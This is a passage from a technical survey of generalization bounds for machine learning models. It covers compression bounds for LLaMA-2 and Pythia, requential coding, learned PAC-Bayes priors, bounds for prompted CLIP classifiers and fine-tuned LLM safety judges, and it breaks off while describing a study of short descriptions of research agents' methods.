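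For the 2-bit 70B model, the bound on the error rate is 56.2 percent. The penalty for the code accounts for about 20 percentage points of this and subsampling 10,000 tokens for another 1.2, which leaves an observed error rate of roughly 35 percent. A held-out bound from the same 10,000 tokens would be much lower, at about 36 percent. The same calculation gives about 41 percent for the 7B model, so the larger model would have the better guarantee instead of the worse one. A held-out bound also wouldn't require quantizing the models. Because 10,000 tokens drawn at random from such a huge collection come mostly from different documents, the result would apply to new contexts as well as old ones.

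If all of Amber was in the training data, a held-out bound would be invalid and the penalty would be necessary. Probably only part of it was. Amber includes other web text and computer code as well as RedPajama, whose makers followed the published recipe for the first LLaMA's training data. A good deal of overlap with LLaMA-2's data is likely, but its extent is unknown. The compression bound holds whatever the overlap, but its penalty adds 3 bits per token for the largest model. Someone who wanted a guarantee for practical use could avoid that penalty by collecting text written after the model's release and computing a held-out bound on it.

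The unknown overlap also affects what we can learn about generalization from the LLaMA-2 bounds. A compression bound is interesting as an explanation because it connects a model's fit to its training data with its performance on new data. To the extent that Amber was new to LLaMA-2, the "training loss" in the formula was already a test loss, so the model's good generalization was an input to the bound. The GPT-2 models with Monarch matrices avoid this problem because Lotfi and colleagues trained them from scratch on OpenWebText and computed the bound on the same text. The bound for these models is 7.65 bits per token, compared with a validation loss of 4.35 bits for an ordinary GPT-2 small.

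## Bounds that tighten as language models grow, 2025 and 2026

The bounds for LLaMA-2 got worse as the models grew, partly because Lotfi and colleagues computed them all on the same 1.2 trillion tokens. Developers normally train larger models on more text. If the text grows as fast as the model, the code length per token stays constant, and the bound can improve as the training loss falls.

### Twenty tokens per weight

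Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed budget, developers can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best compromise in 2022. They trained more than 400 language models, with 44 million to 16 billion weights, and fitted the loss with the formula

loss = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the training text grows. For a fixed product ND, the loss is lowest where p·A/N^p = q·B/D^q. If p and q are equal, the best ratio of D to N is the same for every budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly equal exponents and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per weight. Training at this ratio is called compute-optimal, or Chinchilla-optimal, after Chinchilla,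 a 70-billion-weight model they trained this way.

Later checks mostly support the rule. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent, but that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per weight whichever sizes are used. A new fit to the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives 25.6 with outliers included, with a margin of error that includes 20. The ratio is less certain for the largest models. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted a formula in which model size and data interact. It predicts losses more accurately, and its best ratio differs from the Chinchilla estimate by a factor of 100 at the compute budgets of frontier models.

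A model trained on 20 tokens per weight and stored with 4 bits per weight has a code length of 0.2 bits per training token, or 0.14 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), whether it has a million weights or a trillion. Many developers of open models train on more tokens per weight because a small model is cheaper to run, and their models have even shorter codes per token.

### From the worst case to the typical case

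Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, derived a bound for this regime. Like the LLaMA-2 bounds, it covers only tokenwise risk, not the loss in new contexts. The LLaMA-2 proof used Azuma's inequality, which depends on the full range of possible losses, about 13 nats after smoothing. Actual losses vary much less. David Freedman's 1975 inequality uses the variance of the loss instead, but this is the variance under the true source of the text, which nobody knows. Finzi and colleagues proved a version computable from the model and its training text.

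At each position in the text, let X be the model's loss on the next token, and let Y be a guess at X that depends only on the tokens before it. Finzi and colleagues set Y to the average loss that would result if the next token came from the model's own predictions. Let Δ be a limit on how far X can exceed Y. For a model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the tokenwise risk exceeds the training loss by at most

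Δ·C + S·√C, where C = ln(|K|/δ) / D

S is the loss variation. It is at most twice the root mean square of X − Y, and the exact formula gives about a fifth of that. K is a grid of values that the proof needs.

The proof follows the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1. For a fixed number t between 0 and 1/Δ, each token multiplies the fortune by

exp( t·(expected loss − X) − v ), where v = t·(Y − X) − ln(1 + t·(Y − X))

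For small deviations, v is about half the square of t·(Y − X), so it measures how much the losses vary. With u defined as t·(expected loss − Y), which is fixed before the next token appears, the factor simplifies to e^u·(1 + t·(Y − X)). Its average over possible next tokens is e^u·(1 − u), which never exceeds 1. A fortune that can't go negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on the generalization gap. The best t depends on the data, so Finzi and colleagues used a grid K of 1,000 values. This adds ln 1,000, which is negligible when divided by billions of tokens.

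To cover every model that has a code, one adds the code length as before:

C = ( L(h)·ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ) ) / D

C is now approximately the code length in nats per training token. Azuma's inequality would give a penalty of Δ·√(C/2), while the largest part of the new penalty is proportional to C. With C = 1/9, Δ = 13 and S = 0.1, the penalty falls from 3.1 nats per token to 1.5.

### Where 1.8 nats come from

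The complete bound also includes the costs of prediction smoothing and quantization:

R ≤ r + C·ln V + S·√C + √(2C) + (r_q − r)

R is the tokenwise risk of the quantized and smoothed model, r and r_q are the training losses of the original and quantized models, and V is the vocabulary size. Finzi and colleagues worked through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, and rounded C to 1/9.

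| Term | Formula | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity times the loss of random guessing | C·ln V | 1.22 |
| Loss variation | S·√C | 0.03 |
| Smoothing | √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | r_q − r | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits, compared with 10.8 nats for random guessing.

Two of the entries are rough. In Finzi and colleagues' measurements, the loss variation of a model with a billion weights is closer to 0.4 than to 0.1, which would add about a tenth of a nat. The smoothing term, however, is larger than necessary, because their proof first gives a cost of (1 + C)·ln(1 + C) − C·ln C, then replaces it with the simpler √(2C). For C = 1/9, the exact cost is 0.36 instead of 0.47, and the relative difference grows as C shrinks.

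### The Pythia models

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's training text and many training snapshots are public, so they could choose snapshots taken after about 20 tokens per weight. They rounded the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard quantization method.

The bound and the training loss both improved steadily with model size. The loss variation followed the curve 0.27 + 8,337·N^(−0.54), where N is the number of weights, and fell from about 0.75 for the smallest model to 0.31 at 7 billion weights. But this drop reduces the penalty by only about 0.16 nats. The complexity and smoothing terms depend only on C, which is the same for every model, and at 4 bits per weight they add up to about 2 nats. The quantization gap, a fraction of a nat, also shrank. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better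 fit to the training text, so these results only weakly support the paper's title.

The 12-billion-weight model is missing from the results because it failed to quantize properly. Its snapshot was the only one from the end of a training run, and Finzi and colleagues suspect the cause was the learning rate (the size of the training steps), which developers usually lower toward the end. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found the same pattern in other models. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed nearly constant over some 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply once the learning rate fell. In small models they trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens, the damage after the learning rate fell was about the same for all of them.

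This makes the explanation plausible but also raises a doubt about the other Pythia results. Those snapshots came from earlier in training, while someone who trained a model only to the compute-optimal point would normally lower the learning rate before stopping. Such models could have larger quantization gaps than those Finzi and colleagues measured.

### The area under the training curve

For C itself to fall, the code must grow more slowly than the number of weights. Finzi and colleagues give two reasons to expect such codes to exist. One is that rounding the weights changes the loss little in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so larger models need fewer bits per weight if the curvature of the loss is concentrated in few enough directions. This argument requires a certain measure of total curvature to grow more slowly than √N, but Finzi and colleagues conclude only that it grows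 more slowly than N, and they show curvature spectra only for the 70-million-weight model.

The other reason comes from prequential coding, which A. Philip Dawid and Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1984. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, which takes log₂(1/p) bits if the network gives the token probability p. Both then train their networks on that token, which keeps the two copies identical, and repeat the process for the next one. At the end, the receiver has the whole training text and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted any weights. The length of the message is the sum of the losses on each token just before the network trained on it, which is the area under the training curve.

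The method works well when the data are predictable. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used a version of it to encode the MNIST labels, given the images. The message was 4,100 bits long, about 2 percent of the length of the plain list of labels, and the final network classified 99.5 percent of test images correctly.

For a language model, the message is too long to give a useful bound because it contains the entire training text. With a loss of 2 nats per token, C would be at least 2, and the term C·ln V would exceed 20 nats. Finzi and colleagues therefore subtracted the number of bits needed to encode the text with the finished network. The difference is the area between the training curve and the final loss.

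The subtraction relies on an identity for Kolmogorov complexity. Up to small terms, the shortest program for the text and the network together is as long as the shortest program for the network plus the shortest program for the text given the network. The length for the network alone is therefore the joint length minus the length for the text given the network. The prequential message gives an upper limit on the joint length. An upper limit on the difference also requires a lower limit on the length being subtracted, but encoding the text with the finished network only gives another upper limit. If another program could use the network to encode the text in fewer bits, the subtraction would remove too much.

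*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) raises this objection and adds that the resulting short program for the network might take far too long to run. The running time doesn't affect a generalization bound, but the original objection does. Finzi and colleagues write their estimate as an inequality but concede that the subtracted part is "not a strict lower bound", so bounds that use this estimate are not guaranteed to hold.

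For the Pythia models, the estimate grew as about 600,000·√N bits. That is 19 bits per weight for a model with a billion weights and 7 for one with 7 billion, so 4-bit quantization gives a shorter code for every model tested. The two codes would be the same length at around 20 or 30 billion weights (the paper gives both figures), but the exponent of 0.5 has a margin of error of 0.1, so the actual size could be far from either.

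The Chinchilla formula predicts similar growth. The network gains less from each new token, and the area between the training curve and the final loss grows as D^(1−q), or D^0.63 for a fitted q of 0.37. The estimated complexity per token then falls as D^(−0.37). Finzi and colleagues note that this does not explain why training curves have that shape.

### Requential coding

A prequential message is long because it specifies the exact training text, although other text from the same source would have trained an equally good network. In *Requential Coding*, published in July 2026, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) avoid this cost by encoding a random sample instead of a particular one. Hinton and van Camp had saved bits in a similar way when they encoded a random draw of each weight. The algorithm works as follows:

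1. The encoder and the decoder start with the same untrained network, called the student, and the same seed for a random number generator.
2. From the seed, both can generate the same numbered list of candidate batches of text, drawn from the student's own predictions.
3. The encoder also has a teacher, a network that learns from real text. It uses the teacher's probabilities to select one candidate, by a rule that makes the selected batch a random draw from the teacher's predictions. It sends only the candidate's number.
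4. The decoder regenerates that candidate, and both sides train the student on it. They repeat the process from step 2 with the updated student.

The decoder never needs the teacher or the real text. The complete list of numbers is a code for the final student.

The simplest selection rule is rejection sampling. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of a batch x under the student and the teacher, and let R be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x). The encoder goes down the list and accepts each candidate with probability Q(x)/(R·P(x)). This favors batches that are more likely under the teacher, by exactly enough to turn draws from P into draws from Q. If the two networks agree completely, the encoder accepts the first candidate, and its number takes almost no space. A more efficient rule needs on average at most

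KL(Q‖P) + 2·log₂(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21 bits

per batch. With batches of 100,000 tokens or more, the last two terms are negligible, so the code length is practically the sum of the KL divergences over training. This is roughly the area between the student's training curve and the teacher's. In tests with 100-million-weight models, it came to between a tenth and a hundredth of the prequential cost per token.

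A good teacher must be better than the student but not too different from it. Qiu and colleagues gave both networks the same architecture and initial weights, so the divergence started at zero. They also averaged the teacher's weights over recent steps to remove noise. Periodically, they paused the student, reset the teacher to the student's weights, and trained the teacher on real text until it recovered its earlier loss. The new teacher was usually closer to the student than the old one.

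Computing a bound doesn't require running the encoder, because the theorem only requires the code to exist. Qiu and colleagues drew each batch directly from the teacher, which produces students with the same distribution as real encoding would, and added up the divergences. This takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The length of a real message would vary by chance, but they estimate the variation at under 1 percent with 99 percent probability.

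Running the encoder is impractical because it has to search through about 2^KL candidates per batch, where KL is the KL divergence in bits. At 1 bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, a batch of 524,288 tokens has a divergence of about 26,000 bits. Splitting the batch into small blocks shortens the search but lengthens the code. Decoding takes about as long as ordinary training.

### Shorter codes for larger models

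Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes and measured each model's code length when it reached the smallest model's final loss. The models had up to 247 million weights on OpenWebText and a set of small images, and up to a billion on FineWeb, another collection of web text. On all three datasets, larger models had shorter codes at the same loss, and the largest needed much less than 1 bit per weight. An ensemble of eight networks that averaged their predictions, each with 77 million weights, could also match the final loss of a single such network with a shorter code.

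Lotfi and colleagues found that larger image classifiers had longer codes. Requential coding reverses that trend for models that generate text or images, because larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens and the code grows with every step of training. Quantization can't benefit from this because it starts from the finished weights and uses at least 1 bit for each.

The comparison is between a large model early in training and a small model at the end. If the large model continues to a lower loss, its code gets longer. Decoding a large model also takes more computation per token, which Qiu and colleagues say explains part of its advantage. They suggest that small models might have shorter codes too if a larger model helped to encode their training data.

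### A certified gap of 0.26 nats

Unlike the earlier estimate, the requential code is a valid code, so its length can be used in Finzi and colleagues' bound. Qiu and colleagues first held the data at 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText and varied the size of the model. The bound fell from 1.51 nats per token at 1.7 million weights to 1.38 at 247 million. Each token is one of 96 characters, so random guessing has a loss of 4.56 nats per token, and these bounds aren't comparable with bounds for models whose tokens are word fragments.

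By the same formula, a code of 4 bits per weight would give a penalty of about 0.1 nats for the smallest of these models and 2.5 nats for the largest. With a fixed amount of data, quantization is therefore competitive only for small models. The requential bound improves with size because the training loss falls by more than the longer code adds to the penalty.

At 20 tokens per weight, the penalty for the model with 247 million weights was 0.26 nats, which the formula implies is a code of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 bits per weight. A 4-bit code would give a penalty of about 1.2 nats. The bound again overstates the penalty for the requential code by using √(2C) for the cost of smoothing. The exact expression from Finzi and colleagues' proof would reduce it to about 0.17 nats.

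Qiu and colleagues compared their bounds with those from an idealized 4-bit quantization, which assumes that rounding does no harm. They applied this quantization to ordinary models trained directly on real data. Both choices favor quantization, but the requential bounds were still better at 20 tokens per weight. The LLaMA-2 models had only 2 bits per weight, which is a harder standard to beat. But Qiu and colleagues report codes of about 1 bit per weight for compute-optimal language models, which would beat even lossless 2-bit quantization.

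The code length per weight also fell as the models grew. On each data set, it followed a power law across the five largest models but not the smallest ones. If the trend continued, C would approach zero as models and data grew together, and so would the certified gap. Finzi and colleagues had predicted this from the prequential estimate. The requential results confirm the decline with a valid code, but only up to a billion weights. Extrapolating beyond that size assumes that developers keep to a fixed ratio of tokens to weights.

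The gap would also shrink more slowly than C. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a better treatment of smoothing could make the gap proportional to C, and the exact expression comes close to this. But the loss-variation term S·√C would remain, and in their measurements S appears to level off at about 0.27.

### Repeated data and the distilled student

Requential code length also varies with the training data in a way that quantized code length doesn't. Qiu and colleagues found that after one pass through 5 billion tokens, models trained on random strings or simple repeating patterns had short codes, models trained on images had longer ones, and models trained on text had the longest. The codes for random strings are short because a model can't learn to predict anything from a single pass through them, even though they contain a lot of information.

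In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The penalty soon rose faster than the training loss fell, so the bound was lowest after about one pass. They interpret this as a prediction of gradual overfitting. The predicted direction is right, since a model can memorize data it sees repeatedly. But as they acknowledge, the code adds bits at every step and never removes any, even for information that the student later loses. The penalty would therefore rise with further training whether or not the model was memorizing, and a rising upper bound doesn't imply a rising test loss.

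The requential guarantees cover the student, which trains only on text from the teacher, but not the teacher itself. The bound includes the student's loss on the real training text, so it accounts for any accuracy lost by training on the teacher's text. Applying the method to an existing model would require training a student to imitate it, and the guarantee would cover only that student.

The disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues could extend the guarantee to the teacher, but it would add little for next-token prediction. Measuring disagreement requires new text, and that same text could be used to compute a held-out bound for the teacher directly.

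### Counting the features of a frozen model

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) propose measuring a model's complexity by its internal activity instead of its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. With both networks fixed, the only choice left is which P of the dictionary's m features to allow. The penalty depends on the number of possible choices, whose logarithm is at most P·ln(em/P), which they call the Sparse Semantic Dimension.

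The bound assumes that both networks are fixed before the evaluation sample is drawn, that the text sequences in that sample are independent, and that a pool of P features contains every active feature for nearly all new inputs. With 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained bounds of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights. Random guessing gives 15.62 and 17.97 bits, respectively. When they used a smaller sample to find the pool, the GPT-2 bound rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous.

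The pools were hardly sparse, containing 24,399 of the 24,576 features for GPT-2 and 98 percent for Gemma-2B. The GPT-2 pool can be specified by listing the 177 features left out, which takes about 1,050 nats, whereas the formula P·ln(em/P) gives about 24,600. Using the smaller number would reduce the penalty for GPT-2 from about 7 bits to 1.4.

If the pool included the whole dictionary, there would be no penalty for choosing the pool, and the bound would be an ordinary held-out bound. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model gives a tighter result. They defend their version as an explanation that connects generalization to sparse internal features. But the penalty depends on the whole pool, which contains nearly the whole dictionary, even though each token activates at most 64 features.

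## Priors learned from data, and pretrained models used as priors

A PAC-Bayes prior has to be independent of the examples on which we compute the bound, but it can depend on any others. We can therefore split the training set, learn a prior from one part and compute the bound on the rest. The posterior can still depend on both parts. Let P₁ be the learned prior, n₂ the number of remaining examples and r₂(Q) the posterior's average error on them. The Langford–Seeger bound, in the form that *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives, then becomes

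kl( r₂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√n₂/δ) ) / n₂

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for computing the bound, so it tightens the bound only if the divergence shrinks by a larger proportion. If half the examples go to the prior, the divergence must fall by more than half. Amiran Ambroladze and colleagues proposed the split in 2007 and found that it doesn't always help, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recount in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*. For neural networks the gain can be large, because when the prior is centered on partly trained weights, the divergence reflects only the rest of the training.

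In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy proposed using differential privacy to avoid the split. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one example barely changes the distribution of its output. A prior learned this way can use the whole training set because any single example has little influence on it, and the bound grows by an amount that depends on the size of that influence. In 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used learned priors to train randomized networks and compute bounds on their error, which they called risk certificates.

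### Why early data help

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, asked how good a prior could be without using any of the training set. For bounds that are linear in the divergence, the best such prior is the posterior averaged over all possible training sets, which someone could compute if they knew the true data distribution. They constructed a problem where even this ideal prior gives a vacuous bound, while a prior that depends on some of the sample gives a good one.

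One example is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples whose inputs are mostly noise. It learns in a single pass with decreasing step sizes, so the noise in the first few examples has a large effect on the final weights. A prior can account for this noise only if it depends on those examples. With a prior that depends on the first 24 examples, the bound computed on the other 76 is about 15 percent.

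To see whether SGD behaves similarly, they trained each network twice, once on the full training set and once on an initial fraction of it. Both runs began with the same examples in the same order. The prior was a Gaussian centered on the weights from the partial run, and the posterior was a Gaussian centered on those from the full run. For a LeNet-5 on MNIST, the best bound was about 11 percent, compared with Zhou and colleagues' 46 percent. Training the network to a lower training error made the bounds worse, apparently because the extra steps moved the weights in ways that couldn't be predicted from the partial run.

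Dziugaite and colleagues also optimized the posterior to minimize the bound, as Dziugaite and Roy had done in 2017. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this gave a randomized network with an error rate of about 20 percent and a bound of about 23 percent. Ordinary SGD reached an error rate of 16 percent. The randomized network's error kept falling as they used more of the images to learn the prior, up to about 90 percent.

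Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues combined learned priors with their compression method for image classifiers. Their error bound fell from 11.6 to 1.4 percent on MNIST, from 58.2 to 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 93.5 to 40.9 percent on ImageNet.

### A certificate for the prior

These numbers are less of an advance than they seem, because if the posterior equals the learned prior, the divergence is zero and the bound is just a test of the prior on held-out data. The CIFAR-10 result of Dziugaite and colleagues comes close to this. If 5,000 images remained for the bound, an error of 20 percent and a bound of 23 percent imply a divergence of at most about 20 nats, compared with 5,144 nats in the first nonvacuous bound for MNIST. Nearly all the learning in the CIFAR-10 result therefore happened while training the prior, and the divergence does not include it.

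Lotfi and colleagues made this objection to learned priors in general, including their own. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the objection: such bounds are best described as validation bounds, because they use held-out data much as cross-validation does. They confirm that a network generalizes but don't explain why. If the prior is independent of the sample, the bound's complexity term must cover everything the network learned from the sample, so a short code reveals something about the network and the data. On this view, the 58.2 percent bound for CIFAR-10, which uses a data-independent prior, is more informative than the 16.6 percent bound, which uses a learned one.

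Dziugaite and colleagues accept much of this. They call a held-out test bound "useless for understanding" because it only certifies that a classifier generalizes. They defend learned priors by arguing that a network may generalize because of some favorable property of the data source, which the bound must then capture, and that estimating this property can require data. In their paired training runs, for example, a run on part of the data predicted the final weights fairly well, a fact about SGD that no test set would reveal. But the defense is much more convincing for a prior learned from a tenth of the data than for one learned from nine tenths.

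### Comparison with a plain test set

A held-out test set is the obvious alternative if we only want a guarantee. For a classifier chosen without looking at the test set, the number of test errors follows a binomial distribution. The tightest bound is the largest error rate at which we would see this few errors with probability at least δ. A common approximation, the Chernoff bound, is kl(r‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, where r is the test error. The PAC-Bayes bound with Q equal to P has the same form but adds ln(2√n) to the numerator.

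The differences between the binomial, Chernoff and PAC-Bayes bounds matter when the test set is small. Suppose a classifier makes 3 errors on 30 examples. At 95 percent confidence, the binomial bound on its error rate is 23.9 percent, the Chernoff bound is 28.2 percent, and the PAC-Bayes bound is 36.1 percent. With 10,000 examples, the three would be almost the same.

Setting aside half of a sample of 60 for testing can badly hurt the classifier, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound lets it learn from every example. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* tests whether this advantage is enough. The experiments use artificial one-dimensional classification problems with about 30 to 60 examples, which are simple enough that an algorithm can learn the best prior, learning method and form of the bound from many similar problems. Under these ideal conditions, PAC-Bayes was competitive with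 the Chernoff bound but looser than the binomial bound. The paper also proves that, for any measure of distance between the two error rates, the standard PAC-Bayes argument cannot reproduce the binomial bound when the posterior Q equals the prior P. Doing better would therefore take a new kind of proof.

### Updating the prior in stages

Wu and colleagues address a different weakness of learned priors. When the data are split, the bound depends only on the examples that weren't used to learn the prior. It doesn't account for whether the prior was learned from ten examples or ten thousand, so any evidence about how good the prior is gets lost. Bayesian updating avoids this problem because each posterior can serve as the prior for the next batch of data.

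Their solution starts from a simple identity. For any number γ,

R(Q) = [ R(Q) − γ·R(P₁) ] + γ·R(P₁)

P₁ is a prior for Q and also a posterior relative to an earlier prior P₀ that doesn't depend on the data. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on R(P₁) can therefore use the entire sample, including the part from which P₁ was learned. Only the difference in brackets has to be bounded on the remaining examples. This difference is often easier to estimate than R(Q), because Q and P₁ tend to make mistakes on the same examples, so it varies less. The usual inequality for binary variables is loose for this difference, which takes more than two values, so Wu and colleagues wrote it as a sum of binary variables and bounded each one separately.

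Splitting the data further and treating R(P₁) the same way gives a chain of priors, each learned from more data than the last. Wu and colleagues report that this method significantly outperformed earlier ones in their experiments.

It also partly answers the objection that bounds with learned priors don't penalize what the prior learned from the data, since the chain starts from a prior that doesn't depend on the sample and the bound includes a penalty for every step. But it multiplies the early penalties by γ at each later stage. If γ were one half, four later stages would reduce the initial penalty to a sixteenth of its size. Most of the guarantee would then come from how later models perform on data that earlier ones hadn't seen.

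### Prompts for a frozen image model

A pretrained model can also act as a prior. Suppose someone freezes its weights and learns only a short instruction or a small adjustment for a new task. If the pretraining data didn't include the task's examples, the whole sample can be used for the bound, and the code only has to describe the instruction or adjustment.

Akinwande and colleagues applied this idea to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns images and text into vectors. To build a classifier, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "This is a dog", and assigns each image to the class whose prompt has the most similar vector. People often adjust the wording until accuracy on the training images is high, but the prompts usually work about as well on new images.

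Akinwande and colleagues simulated overly aggressive prompt engineering by building prompts one token at a time. At each step, they tried all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary and kept the one that most improved training accuracy. Their prior was the language model LLaMA-7B, which assigns each prompt a probability and therefore a code length. The bound applies to a single fixed classifier.

The table shows the results for the largest CLIP model tested. The ImageNet prompts were written by hand in earlier work. The "uniform" bound uses a prior that gives every sequence of tokens the same probability. The code lengths are inferred from the bounds using McAllester's formula.

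| Data | Training images | Code (inferred) | Training error | Test error | Uniform bound | Bound with LLaMA prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 210 bits | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 2,200 bits | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 21,000 bits | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

These bounds are tighter than the ones Lotfi and colleagues obtained with learned priors, but the codes for CIFAR-10 are suspiciously short. The uniform bound corresponds to ten tokens per class, so 210 bits is only about 1.4 nats per token, compared with 10.8 under a uniform code. That is very low for prompts that a greedy search assembled with no regard for grammar. If LLaMA's figures were too low, the uniform bound of 12.8 percent would still hold, and it is tighter than Lotfi and colleagues' 16.6 percent.

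The prompts also couldn't memorize noise. When Akinwande and colleagues randomized some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, which didn't happen in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with ordinary networks.

A bound of this kind can still favor the worse classifier. With 20 examples per class on CIFAR-10, the prompts had a test error of 13.8 percent and a bound of 63.4 percent. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors had a test error of 3.8 percent, but its bound was 259 percent. Its bound was larger because its many real-valued weights take more bits to describe than the prompts do.

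All of these bounds assume that CLIP's training data didn't include the images used to choose the prompts. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company hasn't released the data. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that overlap could invalidate the bounds, but cite an analysis by CLIP's developers that found only a small effect on accuracy.

### A prompt learned from 160 examples

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get useful bounds from far fewer examples. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments. An automated search proposed and edited prompts for 200 steps to find the one with the lowest bound.

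With so few examples, even a short question can take too many bits to encode. Madras and colleagues therefore gave the language model used as the prior a sentence of context explaining that the text to follow was a prompt for detecting hate speech. The best prompt found with this context was "Is this hate speech?", which took 17.4 nats (25 bits) to encode. Without the context, the best prompt found was "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?", which took 44.5 nats.

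The short prompt had an error rate of 13.1 percent on 160 training examples and 11.2 percent on test data. Madras and colleagues report a bound of 46.8 percent at 90 percent confidence. Their formula is

R ≤ r + √(2rC) + 2C, where C = ( KL + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

but the reported value matches a calculation with C in place of 2C at the end. The formula as printed gives 61.2 percent, which is vacuous for a choice between two labels. Fortunately, the tighter Langford–Seeger inequality gives 37.0 percent with the same inputs, so their main conclusion survives.

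A separate search for accuracy alone produced a long prompt listing characteristics such as race and religion, which carried a penalty of 83 nats. It had a lower training error (8.7 percent) but a higher test error (14.1 percent). This is what one would expect if penalizing length prevents overfitting, but the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

### Safety judges with 80-bit adjustments

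Developers increasingly use language models as judges that decide whether another model's output is safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted existing judges to new safety guidelines and bounded the error of the adapted judges. They kept each judge's original weights fixed and learned only one to four numbers per layer. Fixed random matrices turn these numbers into a change to all the adapted weight matrices in that layer.

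At this size, the scales for the stored numbers can take more space than the numbers themselves. Llama Guard 3, a judge from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers. One 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits, but a separate 16-bit scale for each layer would take another 512. Lamb and colleagues used one scale for the whole model, which reduced the total to 80 bits, plus a few more for the random seed and settings.

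The table gives their results for this judge on four safety benchmarks. The last column is the test error after fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA, for which every bound was vacuous because the codes are so long.

| Benchmark | Examples | Code (bits) | Bound | Test error | Test error, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 80 | 38.2% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 80 | 25.9% | 13.4% | 8.0% |
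| Aegis | 28,984 | 528 | 23.5% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 528 | 20.0% | 18.2% | 14.0% |

On BeaverTails, the bound is within two points of the test error. Lamb and colleagues emphasize that, across five judges, the tightness of the bounds depended more on the length of the adjustment's code than on the size of the judge. This is largely because the penalty is calculated from the code length, not from the judge's size. In the last column, which is a better guide to performance, the judges with much longer codes did better on every benchmark.

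The practical argument for these bounds is that safety labels are scarce and a held-out set would use some of them up. Lamb and colleagues tested this by comparing their PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out bounds. The held-out bounds became tighter once about 10 percent of the examples were held out on the two small benchmarks, or 1 percent on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound stayed within 3 points of each other. Holding out data also did little harm. For a smaller version of Llama Guard, adjustments trained on 90 percent of the data and chosen on the other 10 percent had an average test error of 20.9 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for those trained on all the data and chosen by their PAC-Bayes bounds.

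If the developer changes the model being judged, its system prompt or the mix of user requests, the data source changes too, so the bound has to be recomputed.

### Research agents with 32 tokens

Held-out bounds require data that were not used to choose the model, but held-out data rarely meet this requirement. Researchers reuse the same benchmarks for years and keep whatever scores best. Their methods could therefore overfit the benchmarks, yet they seem to overfit surprisingly little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested one explanation, that successful methods have short descriptions.

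The study used AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus because an agent, unlike a human researcher, can start again with no memory of earlier experiments. On each of eight tasks, from census data to language modeling, one agent ran experiments and saw each model's validation score. Another agent summarized the best method in at most 32 tokens. A third received only that summary and the training data, and tried to reproduce the result.

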